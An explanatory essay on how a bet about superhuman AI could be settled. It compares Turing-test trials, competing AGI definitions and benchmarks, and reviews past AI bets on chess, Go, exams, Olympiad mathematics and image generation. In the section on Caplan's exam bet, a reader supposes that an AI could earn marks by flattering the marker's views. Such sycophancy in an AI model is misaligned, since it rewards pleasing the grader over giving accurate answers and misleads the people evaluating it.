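The main objection to a one-task criterion is that it makes superhuman AI commonplace. Varoquaux (2025), in *AI super-intelligent to play Go, and math?*, asks why nobody calls a calculator super-intelligent although it beats everyone at mental arithmetic. He suggests this is because people specified all its rules and we learn nothing new from it, whereas AlphaZero found strategies that the best Go players had never seen. This distinction fits common usage but would be awkward in a bet, because it could exclude Stockfish, which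 was beating world champions using rules people had written to evaluate positions, long before its developers added a neural network.

### Passing for human in conversation

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to decide which is which. He judged the machine against a man playing a first version of the game, in which the man tries to pass as a woman while a real woman helps the interrogator. The machine does well if interrogators are wrong as often with the machine as with the man.

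Most modern trials use the simpler standard of chance, or 50%. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen gave interrogators five minutes to question both contestants. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it was prompted to play a particular character, and in 36% without that instruction. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, in 23%.

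Other trials gave interrogators more time:

| Machine | Time limit | Interrogators who identified it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 5 minutes | 27% |
| GPT-5, playing a character | 15 minutes | 41% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | None | 97% |
| ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish | None | 47% (8% undecided) |

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) report the 97% in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They also ran Turing's original comparison, and their interrogators identified the man in only 16 of 37 games but the machine in 36 of 37. They suggest that short time limits explain the earlier passes, but length had no significant effect on accuracy in their own games. They also tested GPT-4-Turbo, which was already an old model, and their prompt told it to answer in formal language, whereas the character that Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 used slang.

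The Finnish trial suggests that this difference matters. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected the model to fail, because there is relatively little Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They described the experiment to the model and let it write its own prompt, rather than writing a character themselves. When judges relied on style, especially colloquial language, they were wrong more often than right. They seemed to do better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models, though only 24 of the 178 judgements used that method.

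The model passed under a lenient rule. Segersven and Henttonen used an identification ratio, the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total. With 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, the ratio is (17 − 16)/36, or 0.03, where 0 is chance. The model passed because this didn't differ significantly from 0, a standard that is easier to meet with fewer judges. With only 36, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, and a ratio of 0.36 would mean that judges were right about two-thirds of the time.

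A more basic objection is that the test rewards ordinary human ability and penalises anything beyond it. Bergen says it increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the models won partly by making humanlike mistakes. A machine that instantly multiplied two ten-digit numbers would give itself away. GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators more often than real people did, but this is evidence of superhuman ability only at passing for human. The believer would already win a bet that required only a machine ordinary judges can't pick out. A bet with expert judges and hours of questioning, such as the one between Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil, sets a much harder test.

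### Matching a typical person

Chen, Belkin and colleagues claimed in a February 2026 Nature Comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current language models are already AGI. Their starting definition is a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no individual person has either.

They weigh the evidence in three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields. They think the leading models have reached both. The third tier, which they call superhuman, requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, and they did not claim that any model had reached it. Even if an adjudicator had accepted their whole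 argument in February, the believer would have won a bet on AGI but not one on superhuman AI. The Riemann proof might now count towards the third tier, depending on how much credit Claude gets for it.

An AI that outperforms people at a listed task would satisfy a bet about performance however it produced its answers, so only some of the critics' objections to the Comment would matter in a bet. Two serious objections about what intelligence is would not. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, responding in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that a big enough look-up table could give good answers to any typed question without being at all intelligent. The table would need an entry for each of about 10^1431 possible messages of 1,000 characters, even using only 26 letters and a space, while the visible universe contains around 10^80 atoms. Maudlin accepts that nobody could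 build the table but says it still shows that good output doesn't prove intelligence. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) similarly traces the Comment's claim to functionalism, a theory that defines minds by what they do.

A more important objection is that the models may not perform as well as their scores suggest. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the Comment confuses high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Capraro adds, in remarks that New Savanna (2026) reproduces, that general intelligence originally meant robustness, generalisation and reliability. Chen and colleagues reply that models have solved new, unpublished mathematics problems. This is good evidence of some ability to handle novelty, but weaker evidence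 of reliability over weeks of ordinary work.

Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, argues that Chen and colleagues shift their definition. They start by requiring the ability to do almost everything a human can, but when critics mention tasks that need a body, they answer that a disembodied alien could still be intelligent. Such an alien might be intelligent, but it couldn't do almost everything a human can. An adjudicator would face the same problem, because "almost all" allows some failures without specifying which.

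*Levels of AGI* also leaves this open. To reach its Competent level of AGI, a system must match a median skilled adult on most tasks, and Morris and colleagues place the systems of about 2024 one level lower, at "Emerging". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework treats systems as either narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they instead propose five degrees of generality, based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered, with the top degree covering every human cognitive task. A bet could name one of these degrees, so the two sides would debate the required degree in advance instead of arguing about the word "general" in 2036.

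### A battery built on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, replaces "almost all tasks" with a fixed list of ten areas, including mathematics, working memory, hearing and speed. The list is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' most widely used catalogue of human mental abilities. An AI counts as AGI if it matches a well-educated adult in all ten areas, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 about 57.

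The scores behind those totals are very uneven. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that models do well at reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge but poorly at speed and at storing long-term memories. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. It could use information from its training data or the current conversation, but it couldn't retain anything new from one conversation to the next.

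*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* describes the battery as one in which strength elsewhere cannot hide a severe deficit, but this is true only if the criterion requires full marks in all ten areas. A system with perfect scores in nine areas and no long-term memory would get 90 points, enough to pass if the pass mark were 90. The Kardashev-style scale avoids this by taking the geometric mean of its own scores (multiplying them together and taking a root), so a zero in any area makes the total zero. With nine perfect scores and a tenth at 10%, the ordinary average is 91% but the geometric mean is 79%.

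It is debatable whether a lack of memory should disqualify a system. David Duffy, also commenting on Daily Nous, compares language models to people who can't form new memories because of neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome. These patients are still generally intelligent. But an employer would hesitate to put one in charge of a year-long project, and the believer presumably expects superhuman AI to manage such a project.

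The doubter would win on GPT-5's score. Later models would presumably do better, but even a perfect score on the battery would show only that an AI equals a well-educated adult. A system that could also prove theorems no human has proved would score no higher.

### Learning unfamiliar games

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a system has to press buttons, observe what changes and work out how to win. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so a system that wins only after hundreds of aimless moves loses most of the marks. People can solve all the games, which were meant to be easy for humans and hard for AI.

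GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Both scores date from the same day in September 2026, and this is the only measure here that one model both clearly passes and clearly fails. The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, because each gets the same software. But there is a good case for using the adapter to compare models with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago and it would be unfair to make them reread their notes before each move.

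The doubter could object that people built the harness, so the result partly reflects human engineering. People built the model too, but the objection is much stronger if a developer designs the harness for one particular test. A bet should therefore name the harness, or allow any harness that its makers finished before seeing the games.

Even a score of 99.9% shows only that Astra can learn these games about as efficiently as people who are new to them. The scale can't measure whether a system learns ten times faster than that. The games are also short, so the result doesn't show that Astra could learn a profession, or a language from a few months of conversation.

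### Paid professional work

A bet can depend on whether an AI can do work that people already pay for, rather than on whether it can solve puzzles. Two benchmarks from 2025 take this approach and give very different impressions.

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or writing a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals designed the tasks and produced their own versions. Other professionals then compared a model's version with the human one without knowing which was which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2's work won or tied in 70.9% of comparisons. Because this figure includes ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, for example, it would score 60%.

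The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

Some of this gap comes from the fields covered, since language models are better at documents than at three-dimensional designs. Much of the rest probably comes from how the tasks are set up. A GDPval task supplies clear instructions and the relevant files, and the model delivers its work once. A freelance project often takes days and includes many files that have to be consistent. The main objection to GDPval is that somebody has already done a difficult part of the job by deciding exactly what needs doing.

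On those results, the believer would win a bet on GDPval and the doubter would win one on the Remote Labor Index. Both are about a year old, a long time in this field, so 2.5% is better treated as a starting point than as a measure of today's agents. Neither benchmark compares an AI with the best person in an occupation, and an AI that only matches the average professional isn't superhuman.

### The best human in every field

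Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, sets a far higher bar for AGI than Chen and colleagues do. In January 2026 he defined it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, and stressed "all". Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes his examples. The system would have to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, and create a new genre of art, as Picasso or Mozart did. Hassabis would also require it to control a body as well as elite athletes do. He said at the time that existing systems were "nowhere near" this.

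No person meets Hassabis's definition of AGI either. Einstein, for example, didn't compose like Mozart. Hassabis includes both kinds of achievement because human brains have produced each of them, so a system with fully general intelligence should be able to as well. But an AI that could match the greatest person in every field would be more capable than any individual who has ever lived, so it would satisfy most definitions of superintelligence.

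Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, distinguishes two levels of AGI. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and "full AGI" can also do what exceptional people achieve. Chen and colleagues claim that something close to minimal AGI exists, while Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean something close to full AGI, so they can agree on what every existing model can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

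According to a passage quoted in Tree of Woe's *Well, That Happened Fast*, Chen and colleagues think a demand for discoveries like Einstein's is too strict, because very few humans make them. That's a good reply if the question is whether a machine is as intelligent as a person. It doesn't help someone who has bet on superhuman AI, because a superhuman machine should at least match the best humans. The Riemann proof falls short of Hassabis's standard anyway, since he asks for a machine that comes up with its own breakthrough conjecture, and Riemann made this one in 1859.

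The Kardashev-style scale turns "every field" into a formal rule. Its top level requires a clear lead over expert teams in every family of tasks. It also requires such a lead in at least 95% of families, a redundancy acknowledged in the preprint. With 20 families, a system that lacked a clear lead in one would meet the 95% requirement but still miss the top level.

Because measurements contain errors, an AI that is better than the experts in all 20 families could still fail the test. Suppose its true lead in each family is three standard errors and the rule requires a measured lead of two. The AI would pass any one family about 84% of the time. If the errors are independent, it would pass all 20 only about 3% of the time, or 15% if one failure is allowed. If the test were long enough to make the true lead five standard errors in each family, the AI would pass all 20 about 97% of the time.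 A criterion of "every field" therefore needs very large tests, or the doubter could win by chance.

The preprint adds further conditions, including a high score for cost-effectiveness, a record of finding and adopting new tools, and signs that self-improvement isn't slowing down. These go beyond what most people mean by superhuman. An AI that outperformed every expert and then stopped improving would fail the last condition, and the believer would have good reason to feel cheated.

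No existing system comes close to meeting the rule. The boldest recent claim comes from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Anews. He said that AI could soon become "clearly superhuman" at improving itself, which implies that it isn't yet.

### How one system can be far above and far below people

A system that helps prove the Riemann Hypothesis but can't remember last week seems paradoxical only if we assume that the abilities found together in people must also occur together in machines. A brilliant mathematician can also recognise a face, cross a room and remember a promise, but every healthy human brain does these things, so we hardly think of them as abilities. An AI has only the abilities that its design and training gave it, so it can be good at mathematics and still lack a lasting memory.

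Training improves AI systems most where a computer can check results quickly. Varoquaux explains that AlphaZero became so strong by playing tens of millions of games against itself, each ending in a clear win or loss. He expected mathematics to be next, because software can check a proof, and judging by the proofs of 2026, he was right. Nobody can test wedding plans or hiring decisions millions of times, and it can take ten years to learn whether a hiring decision was good.

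Some weaknesses come from the design instead. Most language models stop learning when their training ends, so they need notes or other software to keep anything new. Such software can matter a lot. Astra's two scores differed widely depending on whether the model had access to its earlier reasoning.

An AI that makes fewer mistakes than a person at each step can still complete fewer long projects. Suppose a project has 100 steps, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. An AI makes a mistake in 1% of steps and never notices, while a person makes one in 3% of steps but catches and corrects nine out of ten. The AI finishes 0.99^100, or 37%, of projects without an error. The person leaves mistakes in only 0.3% of steps, and so finishes 74%. The AI would score higher than the person on a test of single steps but lower on a test of complete projects. These numbers are invented, but a similar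 effect may explain the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

Human abilities are uneven too. Chen and colleagues point out that an octopus can control its eight arms independently, which no human can do, yet nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence. On a list of tasks that suit computers, people would look extremely uneven. But the example bet compares AI with humans, so a list based on human work is the fair one, even though it favours us.

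### Do organisations already count?

If "superhuman" means more capable than any one person, companies and research communities have been superhuman for a long time. Thousands of engineers at a chipmaker together design processors that none of them could design alone, or even fully understand. Research communities have produced vaccines, particle accelerators and proofs that run to thousands of pages.

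Organisations also have uneven abilities. They are far better than individuals at problems they can divide into parts, and often worse at other problems. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against more than 50,000 people, who discussed each position online and voted on their moves. The crowd played much better than most of its members would have alone, but it didn't beat the best individual. Committees are also slow, and we credit every achievement that Hassabis mentions, from relativity to a new style of painting, to a single person.

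There is a reasonable case that some organisations are superhuman at designing chips or sequencing genomes, but the case that any is superhuman at everything is weak. It matters more for the bet that organisations consist of people. The believer can't plausibly have staked $1,000 in 2026 on a condition that organisations might have met centuries earlier. The terms should still exclude organisations explicitly, because by 2036 it may be hard to separate a company's work from its AI's. If a laboratory of 50 scientists and a million AI agents cures a disease, both sides could claim the result.

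A workable rule would count an achievement only if no person contributed ideas or corrections after the AI received the task. That would rule out the laboratory and probably the Riemann proof, for which Alpöge chose the approach. It would still allow large groups of AI agents working together, and there is no obvious reason to exclude them, since they contain no people. The Kardashev-style preprint describes such groups as a likelier route to AGI than any single model.

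The humans should then be allowed to work in groups too. Remarks by Nvidia's Jensen Huang show how much difference this makes. According to R&D World, when he said that AGI had arrived, he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at 0%. Few individuals could create that app, so on Huang's account AI may already beat most people at one kind of business but have no chance against an organisation. The believer would therefore find it far easier to win a bet that compares 100,000 copies of an AI with one person than a bet that compares them with a company on the same budget.

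### Who would win today

Only the first and last rows of this table require an AI to be better than every human. In the others, the threshold is roughly human level, because those measures can't show anything higher.

| Measure | What the AI has to do | Nearest systems | Winner in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow task | Outperform every human | Calculators, Stockfish, AlphaFold | Believer |
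| Conversation | Leave ordinary judges guessing | GPT-4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 | Believer, though expert judges might reverse this |
| A typical person | Do almost all cognitive tasks | Leading language models | Unclear, because "almost all" has no agreed meaning |
| Human-abilities battery | Get full marks in ten areas | GPT-5, about 57 out of 100 | Doubter |
| Unfamiliar games | Learn as efficiently as people | GPT-6 Astra | Believer at 99.9%, doubter at 62.7% |
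| Paid work, set tasks | Equal professionals | GPT-5.2, 70.9% wins or ties | Believer |
| Paid work, whole projects | Satisfy the client | Best agent of October 2025, 2.5% | Doubter, unless agents have improved enormously |
| Every field | Match or beat the best humans | None | Doubter |

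## How were earlier bets on AI settled?

Nobody has yet had to settle a bet on superhuman AI in general. People have bet on narrower things, such as whether a program would beat a particular chess player or draw what a caption describes, and most of those bets now have a result. How well their terms worked is the best available evidence about how the example bet might end.

### Two matches against a named player

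In 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, bet the AI researcher John McCarthy that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Other researchers joined McCarthy's side, and the stakes eventually reached £1,250. The terms only required a program to beat Levy under rules that everybody already accepted, and didn't define intelligence or even good chess.

Levy played the deciding match in Toronto in 1978 against Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University. He drew the first game, won the next two, lost the fourth and won the fifth. The final score of 3½ to 1½ settled the bet in his favor without an adjudicator. For most of the match he kept the position closed, so that the program's search had few captures and threats to find. In the game he lost, he tried a sharp gambit instead.

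Levy was right that no program would beat him within ten years, but he said afterwards that the program he played was much stronger than he had thought possible in 1968. Eleven years after his win, another program, Deep Thought, beat him 4–0. His win showed that the optimists had the date wrong, but it showed very little about what programs would eventually do. A program could also have beaten Levy without being superhuman at chess, since many players were stronger than he was.

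In 1997, Darren Cook made a similar bet with John Tromp, a computer scientist and amateur Go player. Cook bet $1,000 that a program would beat Tromp in a match by the end of 2010. It became known as the Shodan bet, after the Japanese name for 1 dan.

As the deadline approached, Tromp was a 2 dan and one program, Zen, was ranked 4 dan on a public server. In *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), a thread on the forum Life in 19x19, players argued over whether such ranks overstated the programs' strength. John Fairbairn thought they did, because people didn't take games against programs seriously and hadn't studied the programs' weaknesses. He admitted to abandoning games when a program used every second of its time, which presumably gave it the win. Another player said he could give a 3-dan program five handicap stones and still win, but couldn't do that against a 3-dan human. Mike Novack replied that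 the sceptics could have offered results instead of reasons for their belief.

A European 1 dan then beat a 1-dan program by more than 160 points on even terms, and by more than 50 after giving it three stones. After that he narrowly lost two games, with handicaps of two and three stones. He also lost on time to the 4-dan Zen in a position he thought he was winning. These results suggest the 1-dan program was overranked, but the winning margins may exaggerate the gap. Programs of this kind chose moves based only on whether they would win, not by how much, so they played wildly once they fell behind.

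Even a win over a professional could be misleading. Fairbairn once went to Japan to help sell a shogi program written by Levy's team. A senior professional gave the program a four-piece handicap and let it win, and a newspaper then interviewed the visitors about their victory.

None of this affected the bet, because its terms specified an opponent and a match. If Cook had needed only a program with a 1-dan rank on a public server, he would have won, and Tromp would have had good reason to object. Instead, Tromp played Many Faces of Go in the last days of December 2010 and won 4–0.

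The players in *The Shodan Go Bet* kept arguing about what the score meant. The program played its first two games on a machine not much faster than a good home computer, while its 2-dan account on the server reportedly used one about six times as powerful. It moved to faster rented hardware for the third game and still lost, though that game was closer. Novack added that four games were too few to measure anything. If a 1 dan wins a third of even games against a 2 dan, as the players assumed, a true 1 dan would lose four in a row with probability (2/3)^4, or about 20%. The match therefore didn't settle whether a program had reached shodan, the question the bet was named for. Tromp may also have won partly because he had improved. One participant recalled that Tromp was only 1 kyu, one rank below shodan, when he made the bet.

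Zen beat Tromp 3–1 in a rematch in January 2012. Cook would have won the bet if the deadline had been thirteen months later.

### Caplan's examinations

The economist Bryan Caplan set ChatGPT a midterm from his labour economics course and gave its answers 31 out of 100, a D. He took this as a sign that AI was mostly hype. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, offered him a bet, and Caplan (2023) published the terms in *AI Bet!*. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each. Caplan will mark the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six.

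The bet has unusually good terms for handling disputes. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or marked unfairly, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who can replace that exam with an earlier one. If more than four exams are replaced, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets back the $500 he paid in advance. Tabarrok leans towards Barnett's view, since he had told Caplan that existing AIs could already outperform most of their students. But Caplan accepted him, and that leaning is a reasonable check on Caplan, who marks the exams and has bet against Barnett.

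About two months after the D, OpenAI released GPT-4. It scored 73 on the same midterm, well above the 60 needed for an A, and would have come fourth in the class, as Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (2023). He had expected a C that year and a B in three years. He first suspected that the model had learned from his blog post, which contained the suggested answers, though friends assured him that its training data was older. So he tried an exam from a new course with no earlier exams. GPT-4 got 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class (Caplan, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, 2023). A new exam is much better evidence that a model hasn't seen the answers than any assurance about its training data, and the bet gets some of the same protection by using his most recent midterms.

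A bet settled by an exam also depends on consistent marking, which is hard to guarantee. For *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett (2023) gave GPT-4 the labour economics midterm himself and tried to mark it as Caplan would. His total of 66 earned the same grade as Caplan's marking, but their marks for individual questions differed. On a question about inflation and the minimum wage, Caplan awarded 17 out of 20 and Barnett 8, for answers that made much the same argument. GPT-4's answers also varied between runs. It got a true-or-false question about student loans right in Barnett's run but wrong in Caplan's.

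Some of Caplan's readers thought he was testing agreement with his politics. On the new exam, GPT-4 lost five of 15 marks on a question about universal basic income, partly because it missed what Caplan called the real point of an experiment with it, which was to convince supporters that the policy was misguided. One reader wondered whether the next generation of AI would do well by flattering the marker. An AI could gain marks that way, as a student could, and they would count under the terms of the bet.

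Caplan refused to concede in 2023 because he still gave himself a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck. That is about right if the model has a 90% chance of an A on each exam, since it would then get at least five A's out of six 89% of the time, assuming the results are independent. Barnett wasn't sure that GPT-4 was good enough to win. The bet stays open until 2029, and an interviewer for The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) was too quick to tell Caplan that an AI had already met its terms.

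Caplan told the interviewer that he now expected larger economic effects from AI, and sooner. But he had expected so little that effects ten times larger might still not be huge. The bet will show whether an AI can write what Caplan considers an excellent undergraduate answer. He had cared whether AI would live up to its promises, and an A in labour economics is only weak evidence that it will.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

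AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had been debating whether AI would advance gradually or in abrupt jumps. In late 2021 they looked for an event on which their forecasts differed and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the 2022 to 2025 Olympiads would reach the gold-medal standard on that year's problems, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

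Christiano and Yudkowsky staked reputation instead of money. Christiano proposed that observers who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight if an AI won gold, because Yudkowsky had given that outcome twice the probability. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain by the ratio of the probabilities they had given to that outcome, 92% to 84%, or about 1.1. He later called it reasonable to adjust by less, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

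The wording of the bet left unclear when the AI system had to exist. Yudkowsky and Christiano both started from the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing contest for AI systems that imposed time limits and required developers to publish their program before the Olympiad began. Yudkowsky rejected the publication rule because a capable system might exist in private, and restated his forecast as one about "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano kept the condition that the system had to exist before the Olympiad. If a company had trained a model in October 2025 that then solved that July's problems, Yudkowsky might have claimed a win that Christiano's wording ruled out.

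They also named no adjudicator. The play-money Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve to "yes" if either man acknowledged a success. A trader asked who would grade the answers and what would happen if nobody knew how long a model had spent on each problem. Yudkowsky replied on Manifold that he expected the two bettors to work it out.

Training data caused the most argument. In early 2025 one trader said a gold-level score on the 2024 paper should count if OpenAI could confirm its model had never seen the problems. Another answered that the model had to exist before the Olympiad it was taking. Christiano settled this in advance by saying he would now judge only by the 2025 contest. A third trader, on Manifold, had worried that a company would train on the 2025 problems and then claim to have filtered them out, which outsiders couldn't check.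 Christiano's condition dealt with this too, because a model can't be trained on a paper that doesn't exist yet.

Time limits were already an issue in 2024, when two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of gold. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. People also translated the problems into formal language for the systems.

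On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems within the contestants' time limits, for 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. OpenAI had recruited former medallists to mark the answers. Two days later Google DeepMind reported the same score for a version of its Gemini model, also within the time limits, and the Olympiad's coordinators had graded its work. Anyone who distrusted OpenAI's marking could rely on DeepMind's result. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened, and the market resolved to "yes" on 9 December.

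A smaller bet between a LessWrong user and Michael Vassar spelled out more of this in its terms. It used the terms of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which counted only the most recent Olympiad, and dropped the requirement to publish the program. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed beforehand to rule on any disagreement. One commenter wanted to exclude any AI that had trained on old contest problems, but others pointed out that human contestants practise on them for years.

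Traders knew that such details could change the odds. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* required human time limits and a report within a month of the contest. When it put the chance of a win at about 70%, real-money markets put it at only 30%, and a trader on Manifold suggested that those markets probably required an open-source system. If so, that one extra condition had more than halved the estimated chance of a win.

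Yudkowsky won because he gave the event a much better chance than Christiano did, but if he is held to 16%, he also thought it would probably not happen. His Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, whereas someone who had said 50% would have scored 0.25. It's also hard to see how the result helps decide whether AI progress is gradual or comes in sudden jumps. AI went from just below gold to gold in a year, which looks fairly gradual.

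Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem. Under his rule for identifying it, the hardest problem in 2025 was the sixth, which neither company's system solved. The results therefore met one criterion but failed another that sounds only slightly stricter. Five school pupils solved all six problems, so the AI systems' performance at the Olympiad was excellent but not superhuman.

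### Pictures that match a description

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor that image generators would learn to follow complex descriptions within three years. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw a fox and lipstick, but often put the lipstick on the wrong character. It lacked compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the right arrangement.

Alexander (2025) reprints the terms in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. They list five prompts, including one for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick and another for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert. An AI would make ten images for each prompt, and Alexander would win $100 if at least one of the ten was correct "in every particular" for three of the five prompts. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, would judge any disagreement. The bettors allowed robots in place of people because some generators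 at the time refused to draw people.

That September, Alexander got some good results from Google's Imagen and announced that he had won the three-year bet in three months. Readers objected that the pictures weren't quite right. Staff at the data-labelling company Surge AI then assessed the pictures and agreed with the objectors. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait for the deadline.

Results from later image generators were much harder to dispute. The LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* reports that Imagen 3 got four of the five prompts right before the deadline, with only four images for each. It failed on a stained-glass picture of a woman with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better, and in the summer of 2025 Branwen agreed that Alexander had won.

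The criterion set a strict standard for each picture, but a generator could pass without meeting that standard reliably. Suppose that a generator gets only 7% of its images right. It has a 52% chance (1 − 0.93^10) of producing at least one correct image in ten, and about a 53% chance of winning the bet by doing so on three or more prompts out of five. This leniency made sense in 2022, when people picked the best of ten images anyway, but "can follow complex descriptions" suggests a more dependable system.

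In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Gary Marcus (2025) accepts that Alexander won the bet as specified, but objects to the larger claim that AI had mastered compositionality. He accuses Alexander of proving a mild claim and then treating it as support for a bold one. Marcus also argues that developers can train on publicly known examples. Image generators still had trouble with his own harder prompts, such as one for a woman writing with her left hand and a watch showing 3:20. Generators tended to set every watch to 10:10.

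Marcus is right that five prompts can't show that a general problem is solved. But critics had said such systems couldn't draw pictures like these because they had no grasp of structure. When a later system draws them correctly, and handles many new combinations that readers invent, the critics need to revise their explanation. A generator that parses "left hand" correctly but draws the right hand has a different fault from one that fails to link the lipstick to its wearer.

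### Did the narrow claims settle cleanly?

Even a narrow bet could be hard to settle. Levy's bet covered the whole of chess but caused no dispute, because the score of a chess match follows from the moves. Alexander's covered only five sentences and caused the angriest dispute, because somebody had to look at each picture and decide whether it was "correct in every particular". People can disagree even about simple particulars. When Alexander's readers argued over whether the basketball in one of his later pictures was red or orange, one of them measured the pixels. The ratio of red to green was about 5 on the ball, compared with roughly 1.5 for an actual orange.

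What a bettor can do to avoid losing also matters. Levy and Tromp had every reason to play their best, which made their matches better tests. Caplan can help himself by grading harshly, but that would make his exams a worse test, so his terms need Tabarrok. Alexander had a similar conflict of interest when he judged his own pictures in 2022. These five bets are well known partly because people wrote about them. Bets that were quietly dropped or ended in a quarrel are harder to find, so the record probably makes such bets look easier to settle than they are.

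A narrow win says more or less about general intelligence depending on which other abilities come with the one tested. The LessWrong user who bet on Olympiad gold thought that once AI beat people at mathematics, nothing fundamental would remain. Others replied that machines can master a skill without general intelligence even when people need general intelligence for it, as happened with Go. Later evidence gives each side some support. Within fifteen months of the Olympiad results, OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers written by one of its models, so AI began producing research mathematics in quantity soon after winning school-level gold. But in October 2025, three months after the gold medals, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed only 2.5% of its freelance projects to a client's satisfaction.

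All five criteria also required only what some people could already do. The systems had to beat a strong master or a good amateur, equal an A student or a medal-winning pupil, or draw what any competent illustrator could draw. There were people who could both do each task and recognise success, but we can't assume there will be for the example bet.

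## What do the open bets on general ability rest on?

Several bets on whether AI will become generally intelligent are still open. A match score or an exam mark couldn't settle them, so the bettors rely on a fixed test, a panel with a list of tasks, one trusted person, an official statistic, or a question borrowed from a forecasting site. None of these bets is on exactly the believer's claim, but the example bet could copy any of their methods.

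### A fixed test

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was to be the first wager on Long Bets. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. A committee of three runs the test. Kapor and Kurzweil each serve on it or send a representative, and those two members choose a third whose position is between theirs. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge chats by text with the computer and with each foil for two hours each, so a single trial includes 24 hours of interviews.

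Afterwards, every judge labels each of the four candidates human or machine and ranks them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or exceed those of at least two foils. Without the ranking, a lenient judge could help the computer by calling everyone human.

Kurzweil could fail the ranking test and lose the bet even with a machine that nobody can tell from a person. Suppose a computer imitates people so well that the judges rank the candidates at random. Its median rank is 3 or 4 half the time, which always meets the condition, and ties raise its chance of passing to 9 in 16, or 56%. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't set how many the computer must pass. On the ranking alone, it would pass at least one of three trials 92% of the time, at least two 59% of the time, and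 all three 18% of the time. The committee needs to settle the required number before the test.

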